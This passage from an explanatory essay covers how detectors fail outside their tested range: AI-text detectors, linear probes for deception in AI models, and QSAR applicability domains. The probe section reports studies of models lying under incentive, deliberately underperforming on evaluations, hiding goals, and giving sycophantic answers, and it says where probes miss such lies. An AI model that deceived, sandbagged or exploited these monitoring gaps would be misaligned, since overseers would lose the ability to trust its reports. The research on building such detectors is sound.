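The philosopher Cameron Buckner proposed in 2020 that deep learning needs a theory of artifacts. Buckner was writing about adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a model misclassify them. Experiments had suggested that these changes can contain patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the right answer on ordinary images. Such patterns might be real features of the world or by-products of how networks process images. Even a by-product can be useful to someone who understands it. For example, lens flare comes from the way light interacts with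 a camera, but a person who knows this can use it to work out where the sun was. With a theory of artifacts, researchers could tell which patterns to ignore, correct for or use.

The main objection is that networks may not have enough in common for such a theory. Antun and colleagues found that the changes that disrupted one network, and the artifacts that resulted, were completely different from those for another. However, AlphaFold 2's false structures fall into recognisable types, chiefly long helices and β-solenoids, and Sarti and Cazals used such patterns to build their score. One model's artifacts can therefore be catalogued, but the catalogue may need revising for each new version. AlphaFold 3, for example, produced more β-solenoids than AlphaFold 2 and gave them lower confidence.

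## Detectors of AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text can end up outside its tested range in two ways. Companies release new language models, which mostly causes misses, and people submit kinds of writing that the detector wasn't tested on, which can cause false alarms. Attempts to reduce one kind of error often increase the other.

### Two designs

The older design measures how predictable a text is. A language model goes through the text word by word and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The detector takes the probability of the word that actually came next and averages over all n words:

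average log-probability = (1/n) × Σ ln p(word | the words before it)

Perplexity, which is e raised to the negative of this average, is easier to interpret. It would be 2 if every word had a probability of 0.5, and 20 if every word had a probability of 0.05. Language models tend to generate words to which they assign high probability, so the detector flags text with low perplexity.

The trouble is that people write predictable sentences too. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, points out that a proper test would compare two probabilities:

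likelihood ratio = p(text, if AI wrote it) ÷ p(text, if a person wrote it)

Perplexity roughly measures how likely a machine is to write a text, but not how likely a person is to write it. A stock phrase in a business letter is likely whether a person or a machine wrote the letter, but a perplexity detector treats it as evidence of a machine. Some newer methods correct for this. Fast-DetectGPT compares the text's probability with that of alternative wordings, and Binoculars compares the predictions of two models. Smirnov measured how often each method scores a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal one, where 50% would mean no preference. The figure was 91% for an older method that uses the rank of each word among the model's predictions, 45% for Binoculars and 33% for Fast-DetectGPT.

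The other design is a classifier trained on texts labelled as human or AI, such as Pangram, which many of the 2026 studies tested. According to NeurIPS (2026), an AI conference that has used it to screen papers, Pangram divides a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. The document's score is the share of its windows flagged, so a score of 100% does not mean that AI wrote every word.

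A classifier learns whatever separates its human and machine examples, which may be narrower than machine authorship. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions of the same models trained further to act as assistants. Both were given the openings of human-written texts to continue. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models', and GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Machines wrote both sets, so these detectors seem to respond largely to the style of an AI assistant.

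People can also ask a general-purpose model whether AI wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports few false positives when the most capable models do this. But in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), a smaller model, GPT-5 Nano, flagged as AI-written 47% of research abstracts from 2013–2015, before such models could have written them.

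### What the designs assume about a text

Both designs need enough text to work with. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, suggests a minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). When the NeurIPS organisers ran Pangram on ten papers that ChatGPT had written, the average score was 100% with the default windows but 62% with windows of about 50 words.

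A classifier's performance also depends on the genre of its training texts. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on measurable features such as vocabulary size and repetition. They used two public collections, one with human texts drawn largely from fiction and the other with text from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. The classifiers did well on the kind of text they had trained on and much worse on other kinds, and the most influential features differed between the two collections.

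Detection also depends on language. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that, among the non-English texts of one benchmark, an open classifier caught 36% of the AI-written ones and Pangram 4 caught 71%. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram lists AI translations and reference sections as out of scope in its model card for version 4.1 and warns that extracting text from PDF files can cause errors.

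Predictability detectors also assume that the language model did not see the text in training. In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from a book she had published in 2019, and one detector classified a passage as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. The computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that text from a model's training data tends to be unusually predictable to that model, which may explain this result.

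### A new generation of models

Every design also assumes something about which models wrote the AI text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured what happens when those models change. They took 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, well before ChatGPT. Then 23 model versions, released by OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrote each abstract by condensing it into bullet points and expanding those into a new abstract.

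Nakajima and Mizuno trained classifiers on 3,164 of the human abstracts and one rewrite of each. They set every threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of a separate calibration set of human abstracts. They also converted curly quotation marks, dashes and similar characters to one plain form, because the classifiers could otherwise have used them to tell the abstracts from the rewrites.

Classifiers trained on the version they were judging caught a median of 99.9% of rewrites across the 23 versions. In practice, text from a new model often appears before anyone has trained a detector on it. Classifiers trained only on the same company's earlier versions, which reproduce this situation, still caught more than 85% of rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. The two exceptions were Muse-Glimmer and GPT-5. Classifiers trained on earlier Meta models caught 99.2% of the rewrites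 by Llama 4, but only 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the next Meta model in the study. Classifiers trained on earlier OpenAI models caught 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5.

Even at a higher false positive rate of 5%, the classifiers caught only 14% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Replacing an old detector with a new one would also leave some text undetected. Journals can still receive text from older models, and classifiers trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

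The breaks coincided with changes in vocabulary. Nakajima and Mizuno counted how often each version used each word and compared two versions' frequencies, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and D(P, M) is the sum over all words of P × log₂(P/M). The result is 0 if the two versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. The larger the divergence between two versions, the less well a classifier trained on one detected the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer diverged most from their nearest predecessors. The correlation does not prove that vocabulary caused the failures, but a journal could use a sample of a new model's rewrites to calculate its divergence and decide when to retest a detector.

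None of these failures changed how often the classifiers flagged human abstracts, because the human abstracts had not changed. A journal that tracked only false positives would therefore have missed the failures. The AI-art detectors showed the same pattern when tested on a newer image generator.

### Covering every version at once

A journal could run one classifier for each known version and flag an abstract if any of them raises an alarm. With all 23 classifiers, this caught at least 98.6% of every version's rewrites, but the false positives accumulated. If each classifier wrongly flags 1% of human abstracts and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given human abstract is:

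1 − 0.99²³ ≈ 21%

The measured false-positive rate was 11.9%. It was lower than the 21% expected from independent errors because the classifiers tended to misclassify the same human abstracts. The 23 classifiers produced about as many false flags as 13 independent ones would have.

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained a single classifier on rewrites from all 23 versions. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of human abstracts and had a median miss rate of 2.8%, but it missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though its training data included some of them. When trained on every available rewrite, it missed 38%. Setting one threshold for the 23 classifiers as a group worked better. Together they flagged 1.1% of human abstracts and missed 16% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

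Suppose a journal receives 10,000 abstracts, 2,000 of them rewritten by models. Using 23 classifiers, each with its own threshold, the journal would get about 2,000 correct flags and 952 false ones, so 68% of its flags would be right. Using the single classifier, at its median miss rate, it would get 1,944 correct flags and 64 false ones, so 97% would be right. The single classifier is clearly better for an editor who has to accuse someone, but its misses would be concentrated among authors who used the newest model.

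The commercial product, Pangram 3.3.2, goes even further in trading more misses for fewer false positives. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts (0.02%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.11%). It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, even though Nakajima and Mizuno counted the label "AI-assisted" as a detection. The miss rate ranged from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences.

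These miss rates are hard to reconcile with the 0.14% that *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports for Pangram 3.3 on texts held out from training. The release of new models can't fully explain the difference, because Pangram's misses showed no clear trend with release date. The way a model produces the text also matters. In experiments by Karr and colleagues, Pangram 3.2 missed less than 3% of the abstracts that a model had written from the article alone, but 18% to 36% of those it had rewritten from a human abstract. Rewrites probably keep more of the author's wording, and Muse-Glimmer's stayed unusually close to the originals, but they still had recognisable features, since a classifier trained on them caught 97%.

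### Formal and non-native writing

Innocent authors are at risk when their writing differs from the human writing a detector was tested on. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on English essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL language test. The detectors labelled a large share of these essays AI-generated but rarely mislabelled native speakers' essays, as *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recounts. Non-native writing often has low perplexity, which would explain the result. Turnitin responded that it had found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum. If so, the bias affected texts outside the product's stated range, though a teacher could still submit such a text.

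When a detector produces more false positives for one group of writers than another, the cause could be their English or their choice of subject. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing manuscripts by non-native speakers before and after a native speaker edited them. The 135,389 pairs came from Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works. The team ran 13 openly available detectors without adjusting them and measured false positives on the manuscripts from 2018–2022.

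The false positive rate ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a method based on word rank. The word-rank method's threshold is plainly wrong for this kind of text, and its flags are uninformative. Binoculars may have scored 0% because it flags very little academic prose of any kind. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, it caught a median of only 2.5% of rewritten abstracts.

Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17% to 8%. An author who pays for editing therefore can't know whether it will make a false flag more or less likely.

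Smirnov found that native speakers writing formal prose were the most likely to be falsely flagged. A classifier Smirnov trained flagged 70% of formal student essays at its default threshold. At a stricter threshold that still caught 90% of familiar AI text, it flagged about 8% of formal essays and 0.1% of essays by non-native speakers. Correcting the grammar in the non-native speakers' essays raised their scores, which fits the idea that the classifier responds to polished, predictable prose.

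Smirnov argues that this problem is built into any detector that has to work on unfamiliar models. The reasoning goes as follows.

1. Much of what a classifier learns about particular models does not carry over to new ones. What carries over is mainly a measure of how typical the text is.
2. Formal human writing is also highly typical, so its scores on this measure overlap heavily with those of AI text.
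3. Let δ be the largest difference, over all possible sets of scores, between the share of AI texts and the share of formal human texts whose scores fall in the set. Then the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate for formal writers by at most δ.
4. So if δ is 0.4, a detector that relies on this measure alone and catches 90% of AI text must wrongly flag at least 50% of formal human texts.

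In Smirnov's experiments, detectors set to catch 90% of text from unfamiliar models also flagged 69% of formal human writing from other collections. Recalibrating for formal essays cut their false positive rate from 68% to 42% but shifted the errors to other writers, and more aggressive corrections pushed another group's rate as high as 80%. The third step of the argument is mathematically sound, so the argument depends on whether typicality is really the best signal detectors have. Smirnov tested mostly public detectors, and notes that training on labelled formal human writing does offer a way to avoid the problem. A developer would have to collect such examples for every group of writers it wanted to protect.

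### The best commercial tools

Commercial developers may have done much of that work, because their false positive rates on several kinds of formal writing are now very low.

| Study | Detector | Human writing | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 13 open detectors | Non-native manuscripts, 2018–2022 | 0% to 100% |
| Smirnov | Classifier trained for the study | Formal essays by native speakers | 70% at the default threshold |
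| Karr and colleagues | Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero | 306 abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% for both |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 3.3.2 | 5,000 PNAS abstracts, 2009–2018 | 0.02% |
| *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* | Pangram 4.1 | Human-written documents | 0.00% |

Other checks also found few false positives. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 old web pages, while an open detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false "AI" labels from Pangram or GPTZero, though more if "mixed" labels are counted. Allaham and Diakopoulos found no false positives in their 200 human texts.

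These results don't refute the studies of open detectors, which tested different products, but they show that results for open detectors are poor evidence about Pangram or GPTZero, and vice versa. A university that downloads a free detector can't assume it has Pangram's false positive rate. We also can't infer much from tests on published abstracts about how a detector will handle unedited drafts by people writing in a second language. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* reports that Pangram 3.3 has a lower false positive rate on non-native English than earlier versions, but a teacher would need to know the rate itself.

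Results on newer texts are harder to interpret because nobody knows whether a person or an AI wrote them. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 15% of abstracts from 2023–2025, with rates of 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. They interpret this difference as a sign that detectors behave unevenly across fields. Actual AI use seems a simpler starting explanation, since Pangram flagged none of the older abstracts, including 74 in theology. But that sample is small, and theologians may also have changed how they write.

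Institutions may disagree about whether a detector should flag AI-edited text, and a detector's score can't settle that disagreement. Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts after a model had reworked them, and 80% of the recent ones. Karr and colleagues treat this as a risk to honest authors who use AI within the rules. But their prompt asked the model to improve the prose, not just correct the grammar, so some institutions would consider the flags correct.

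### Screening and disputed flags

In 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar peripheral changes. NeurIPS reports that the chairs screened 969 submissions with Pangram 3.3.2, and 28% received a score of 100%. The chairs then switched to windows of about 100 words, which made a few AI-written sentences less likely to get a long passage flagged.

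The chairs rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, without a standard right of appeal. Of these, 77 scored at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had other evidence against them, such as a second rejected paper by one of the authors. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had either denied using AI or declared nothing. Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and the chairs asked their authors for evidence such as a version history.

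As a control, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or more. The 3/n rule puts an upper bound of 1.9% on the false positive rate, so even if people had written all 969 submissions unaided, we would expect at most about 18 false flags. A lucky control sample therefore can't explain the 178 rejections. However, the control used the default windows, and the published results don't include one with the shorter windows. Switching to shorter windows reduced the share of submissions scoring at least 90% from 43% to 13%, so it probably made false rejections rarer.

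The policy allowed copy-editing by a model, but the control also contained no human papers edited this way. The chairs tested such edits on passages from ten papers, and Pangram flagged none. With ten independent passages, a false-positive rate of 26% would still produce no flags about 5% of the time. A whole paper needs many flagged windows to reach 80%, which gives authors some protection, but one person's editing habits may affect every window. The 178 rejections are therefore good evidence that models shaped most of those papers, but weaker evidence that every author broke the rule. The procedure was fairer for the 123 papers whose authors could submit a version history than for those whose authors could not appeal.

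Individual writers often have no procedure for disputing a detector's result. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter, told NPR that a prospective client had rejected a writing sample because several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote it herself. The client confirmed the screening but said it had based its decision on experience and fit. Agreement between several detectors may be weaker evidence than it looks, because their errors could easily overlap and a short sample gives each one little text to analyze.

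No one else can check McGraw's account from the text alone. NPR describes a June 2026 study that tested four detectors on 160 academic papers and found Pangram the most consistently accurate. Pangram identified AI use in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and AI text, and in 37 of 40 that a person had rewritten from AI text. These are true positive rates for academic papers, so a client can't use them to determine how often Pangram wrongly flags a ghostwriter's sample.

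McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping the inconsistency will look human. If many writers do the same, human writing will differ more from the older texts that developers use to measure false positives, and those measurements will be less reliable for new writing.

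## Detectors of deception in AI models

Detectors of deception in AI models are harder to test than detectors of AI-written text, because researchers disagree about which of a model's false statements are attempts to deceive. Someone testing a text detector can collect essays from before ChatGPT and have a model write new ones, so they know which essays the model wrote.

The most commonly proposed detector of deception is the linear probe. It scores a model's internal activations rather than the text it produces, so it could in principle catch a lie that reads exactly like an honest answer.

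### How a linear probe works

A language model represents each token, meaning a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, each layer produces 8,192 of them per token. To build a probe, researchers record the activations for answers labelled honest and answers labelled deceptive. They then fit a formula that separates the two groups, which Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, write in this form:

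probability of deception = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives w · h.

In a simpler version, w is the average of the deceptive activations minus the average of the honest ones. Suppose each answer had only two activations, which averaged (1, 3) for honest answers and (3, 2) for deceptive ones. Then w is (2, −1). The average honest answer scores −1, the average deceptive answer scores 4, and a new answer with activations (3, 1) scores 5, which looks deceptive. The vector w is a direction, and the score measures how far along it an answer lies.

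Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) labelled their training data as honest or deceptive according to the instruction they gave the model, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. Only this instruction differed between the two groups, because they inserted the same factual statement as the model's answer in both. They left out the statement's last five tokens, so the training data might contain "The blue whale is the" without "largest" or "smallest". They set the threshold to flag 1% of replies to requests from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests.

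### The 2025 results

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on scenarios that gave a model a reason to deceive. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip, and a manager later asks whether it had inside information when it traded. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.96 on such datasets, and its reported true positive rate was at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%.

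Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that performance only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead used the value that 1% of individual tokens exceeded. Correcting the threshold reduced the true positive rate on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. This drop implies that the corrected threshold was higher, and therefore that the original flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

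The 1% figure is also a poor guide to replies unlike Alpaca's. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ran two of the 2025 probes on material they labelled honest but that superficially resembled deception. In these cases, the model was sarcastic, spoke as a medieval peasant, gave "wrong answers only" at the user's request, or translated a deceptive line supplied by someone else. The probes often had high false positive rates. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had acknowledged that their probes may detect topics related to deception.

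The training labels offer one explanation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that probes of this type learn whether the model was instructed to deceive, which matches whether it lied only if it always obeys. In a control experiment, the researchers inserted replies that made no claim, so none could be a lie, and the probes still separated the two instructions.

### Other topics, other lies, other models

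Probes transfer well between topics. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked on the other four. But the probes did little better than guessing (AUC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

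Some reports of transfer are weaker evidence than they appear. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies about science from honest answers. But every lie followed an invitation to play a fiction game and every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so the probe could have been detecting the type of prompt instead of the lie.

Results are much worse when probes are tested on a different kind of lie from the one they were trained on. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on Mistral Small 3.1 and tested them on four sets from Liars' Bench, Kretschmar and colleagues' 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses. The table gives AUCs at two depths in the model. The last column shows probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

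| What the model lies about | Trained on other lies, early layer | Trained on other lies, later layer | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it has a given property, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

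The last column shows that the activations carry usable information. An AUC of 0.13 means that the probe usually gives honest answers higher deception scores than lies. Reversing the scores would give an AUC of 0.87, but nobody would know to reverse them without labelled lies of that kind.

The choice of layer can matter just as much. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of probe on Llama 3.3 and tested it on lies about hazardous knowledge. The AUC was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. At layer 40, the lies scored higher than most honest answers to the same sort of question, but the probe still flagged none of the 139 lies at the threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca replies.

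Al Zami and colleagues built another detector from role-played characters who deny knowing things. It flagged 88% of the lies and about 6% of the honest answers, but most of those honest answers claimed knowledge. It flagged 95% of the 135 honest denials, so it was evidently detecting the words "I do not know".

A probe fitted to one model doesn't work on another, so developers must fit a new probe for each. Cooney and colleagues did this for 31 open models and tested the probes on lies they had prompted the models to tell. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 and tended to be higher for more capable models. Natarajan and colleagues applied the 2025 recipe to Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and got an AUC of only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance. They also trained 2,000 variants of the probe and found that the wording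 of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, far more than the choice of layer or training facts did.

### Whether the model lied at all

All these figures depend on labels that may be wrong. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Chughtai also worked on the 2025 probe.

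Strategic deception can be hard to tell from a learned reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have planned to mislead its owner, or may simply have learned that whining opens the door. The same ambiguity could apply to a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. To resolve it, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes.

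Role-play is even harder to classify. In MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent, and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own upright posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it very often answered that an AI safety researcher would. If the model treats the scene as fiction, it may not be trying to deceive anyone.

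A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think Gemini probably believed it was Qwen, in which case calling itself Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

Many researchers avoid the question of intent by trying to detect knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. A model that gives only wrong answers because a user asked for them is stating knowing falsehoods but deceiving nobody, so flagging it is correct for a detector of knowing falsehoods but a false positive for a detector of deception. Researchers must still establish what the model believes. Smith and colleagues consider using the model's written reasoning as evidence, but this would label any deception that the model doesn't write down as honest.

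Cooney and colleagues describe testing lie detectors as circular, because proving that a model is lying requires a way to detect the lie. Lies that no method can detect never enter the test set, so the measured true positive rate may be too high. They trained 13 models to hide something and kept only answers where the written reasoning revealed it. One model used feminine endings when translating a user's sentence into French, then denied having any information about the user's gender. On these models, the 2025 type of probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, down from 0.85 on prompted lies. An AI judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the cases were selected using that reasoning.

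Labels can also be wrong because the answer key contains errors. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the answer key for one Liars' Bench set, and its output contradicted the key for 34% of the responses labeled as lies. They are unsure how much this affects published results.

### Evidence from broader training

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, make the strongest case that better data can overcome these failures. They assembled 163,016 transcripts and used more complex probes that combine several layers and many tokens. Most of the transcripts contain falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the same conversation, which a reader can label from the transcript alone, without deciding what the model believes.

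They then took two models that denied having a certain hidden goal, though one of them did have it. With a threshold set on familiar data, their best probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this setting. Since the lies and the honest denials came from different models, the probe might have used some other difference between the models. But it also did well at distinguishing a model's true hidden goal from other goals, with an AUC of up to 0.997.

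Ying and colleagues likewise found that a probe trained on all their kinds of lie worked on each kind, including the sycophantic lies. So earlier probes transferred poorly partly because their training was narrow. It is still unclear whether a broadly trained probe would work on a kind of lie that nobody has collected, and Hollinsworth and colleagues describe their dataset as largely artificial.

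### What the error rates cover

Testing a probe on instructed lies does not measure its error rate on unprompted ones. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) tested how well probes transfer between the two in one model, Llama 3.1 70B, using prompts that either ordered the model to deceive or only gave it an incentive to. Probes trained on incentivised deception had an AUC of 0.999 on instructed deception, but the best AUC for probes trained on instructed deception and tested on incentivised deception was 0.918. In a test that sorted answers into fabrications, omissions and honest answers, probes trained on instructed deception correctly identified 99.5% of the honest answers but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

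A developer who had tested only instructed deception would not have known about this loss. Luikham's rates apply to scenarios that another AI wrote to tempt the model, and deception in ordinary use may also differ from those. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple cases might work on strategic deception, but they object that nobody can currently test whether it does.

False positives are easier to measure than misses. Nobody has a set of answers that are certainly strategic deception, but testers can collect many that almost certainly aren't, such as translations, recitations and honest admissions of ignorance. Gupta and colleagues recommend such negative controls. A developer could already publish the probe's false positive rate on each kind of answer, though its miss rate would remain unmeasured.

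### Choosing which outputs people examine

Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors are far from being able to support confident claims about what a model believes. They distinguish this from a weaker hope, that a detector could be one of several tools in an audit, for which a moderate signal is enough.

Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 answers are lies, and a poor probe catches 30% of them while flagging 3% of the honest answers. Someone who reads the 327 flagged answers will find 30 lies, whereas 327 answers picked at random would contain about three. The probe also takes little compute to run, since the model has already produced the activations. A false alarm takes a few minutes of reading, provided nobody treats the flag itself as a finding.

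Reviewers can avoid some of the trouble with thresholds by reading the highest-scoring answers of each kind. This would have helped with the 139 lies about hazardous knowledge, which all scored below the threshold but mostly above honest answers to similar questions. Thresholds can be a problem even for a probe with a high AUC, which may catch little deception when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that caught 57% of falsified episodes at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 19% at a rate of 1%. Those false positive rates are per turn, so a long honest episode has several chances to raise a false alarm.

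How reviewers can check a flagged answer depends on what the model said. If it misreported a result that appears earlier in the transcript, they can compare the two. If it denied knowing something, they can't tell from the denial alone whether it was lying, but they can ask the same question in a neutral setting and see whether it gives the answer. On a service where people write a lot of fiction, reviewers may spend much of their time checking stories, because earlier probes often flagged them.

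An absence of flags is much weaker evidence, since none of Llama 3.3's 139 lies were flagged.

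## How to tell whether one input lies outside the range

Error rates describe groups of inputs, but a teacher or radiologist usually has to decide about one, and first needs to know whether it is the kind of input the detector was tested on. Some checks are simple rules that anyone could apply by hand. Others are themselves detectors, which look for unfamiliar inputs and can also make mistakes.

### Fixed gates

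A gate is a rule that lets an input reach the detector only if it meets a stated condition. A text detector might accept only texts of at least 300 words. A face-search system might require the eyes to be a certain number of pixels apart, and an X-ray model might accept images only from approved scanners. Such rules take little computation, and users can understand them.

A gate can also stop problems that nobody has noticed. At Mount Sinai, a gate that admitted only images from the wards' X-ray machines would have kept out the emergency department's colour-inverted ones, even if nobody had looked at them.

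But someone has to think of the relevant property in advance. The Kenwood images would probably have passed any rule about cameras or resolution, since the inspector general attributed the false alarm to the student's hand. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that this problem affects all of science. Physicists tested Newton's laws for over two centuries before they found conditions where the laws fail, and nobody can define the scope of a model's assumptions once and for all.

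### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists have developed more general methods. They use QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationship) models to predict properties such as toxicity from descriptors, numbers that describe a molecule. A model's applicability domain is the range of inputs for which chemists consider its predictions reliable. OECD guidance requires a defined domain for regulatory use, but developers often leave it out. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers models of thyroid disruption, found no explicit domain for 32 models (about 37%). It also notes that there is no single accepted way to define one.

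The simplest method is to record the lowest and highest value of each descriptor in the training data and reject any input with a value outside those ranges. This doesn't check whether the combination of values is unusual. Suppose a medical model's training data covered adults from 150 to 200 cm tall and from 45 to 120 kg. Someone 200 cm tall who weighs 45 kg is within both ranges, but the data probably included nobody like that.

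The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training points. With two measurements, it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around those points. The tall, very light person would fall outside it.

Leverage measures how far an input is from the centre of the training data, allowing for how spread out the data are:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here X is the table of training descriptors and x is the list of descriptors for the new input. For a straight line fitted to a single measurement, the formula becomes:

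h = 1/n + (x − average)² ÷ (sum of squared distances of the training points from the average)

Suppose a line is fitted to ten training points at x = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Their average is 5.5 and their squared distances from it add up to 82.5, so the leverage of an input x is h = 0.1 + (x − 5.5)²/82.5. Leverage is 0.35 at x = 10 and 0.61 at x = 12. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, which combines leverage with a range check, sets the limit at 3(p + 1)/n for p descriptors and n training compounds. The line has one descriptor and ten training points, so its limit is 3 × 2/10 = 0.6, and x = 12 is outside the domain.

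The limit is conventionally three times the average leverage of the training points, but *Computer-Aided Strategy on 5-(Substituted benzylidene) Thiazolidine-2,4-Diones* uses 2.5 times, which would lower the limit for the line from 0.6 to 0.5. An input at x = 11.5 has a leverage of 0.54, so it would be outside the domain only under the lower limit. A range check would already have rejected it because it is above 10.

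The variance of the fitted line's height at x is the leverage, h, times the variance of the noise in the data, so the line is about 2.5 times as uncertain at x = 12 as at the centre. But this assumes that the true relation is still a straight line at 12. Leverage depends only on the x values, so it can't show whether the relation bends there.

Leverage can also miss gaps in the training data. Suppose the training points are 1 to 5 and 101 to 105. An input at 53 is at their centre, so it has the lowest leverage and lies within both the range and the hull, yet the nearest training point is 48 away. Measuring the distance to the nearest training points would reveal the gap, but the user has to choose a distance measure and a cutoff.

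*Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* tested such methods on the same compounds. Most of the methods placed several compounds the model predicted badly outside the domain, which suggests that checking the domain has some value. The convex hull and a method based on probability density excluded the most compounds, which limited the models' use.

### Why the hull fails for images and text

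The hull becomes useless when each input consists of thousands of numbers. Suppose a training set has 1,000 inputs with 1,000 independent measurements each. On any one measurement, a new input of the same kind has a 2 in 1,001 chance of being higher or lower than every training input. The chance that it stays within the range on all 1,000 measurements is:

(999/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 14%

A range check would therefore reject 86% of perfectly ordinary inputs. The hull lies within those ranges, so it would reject even more.

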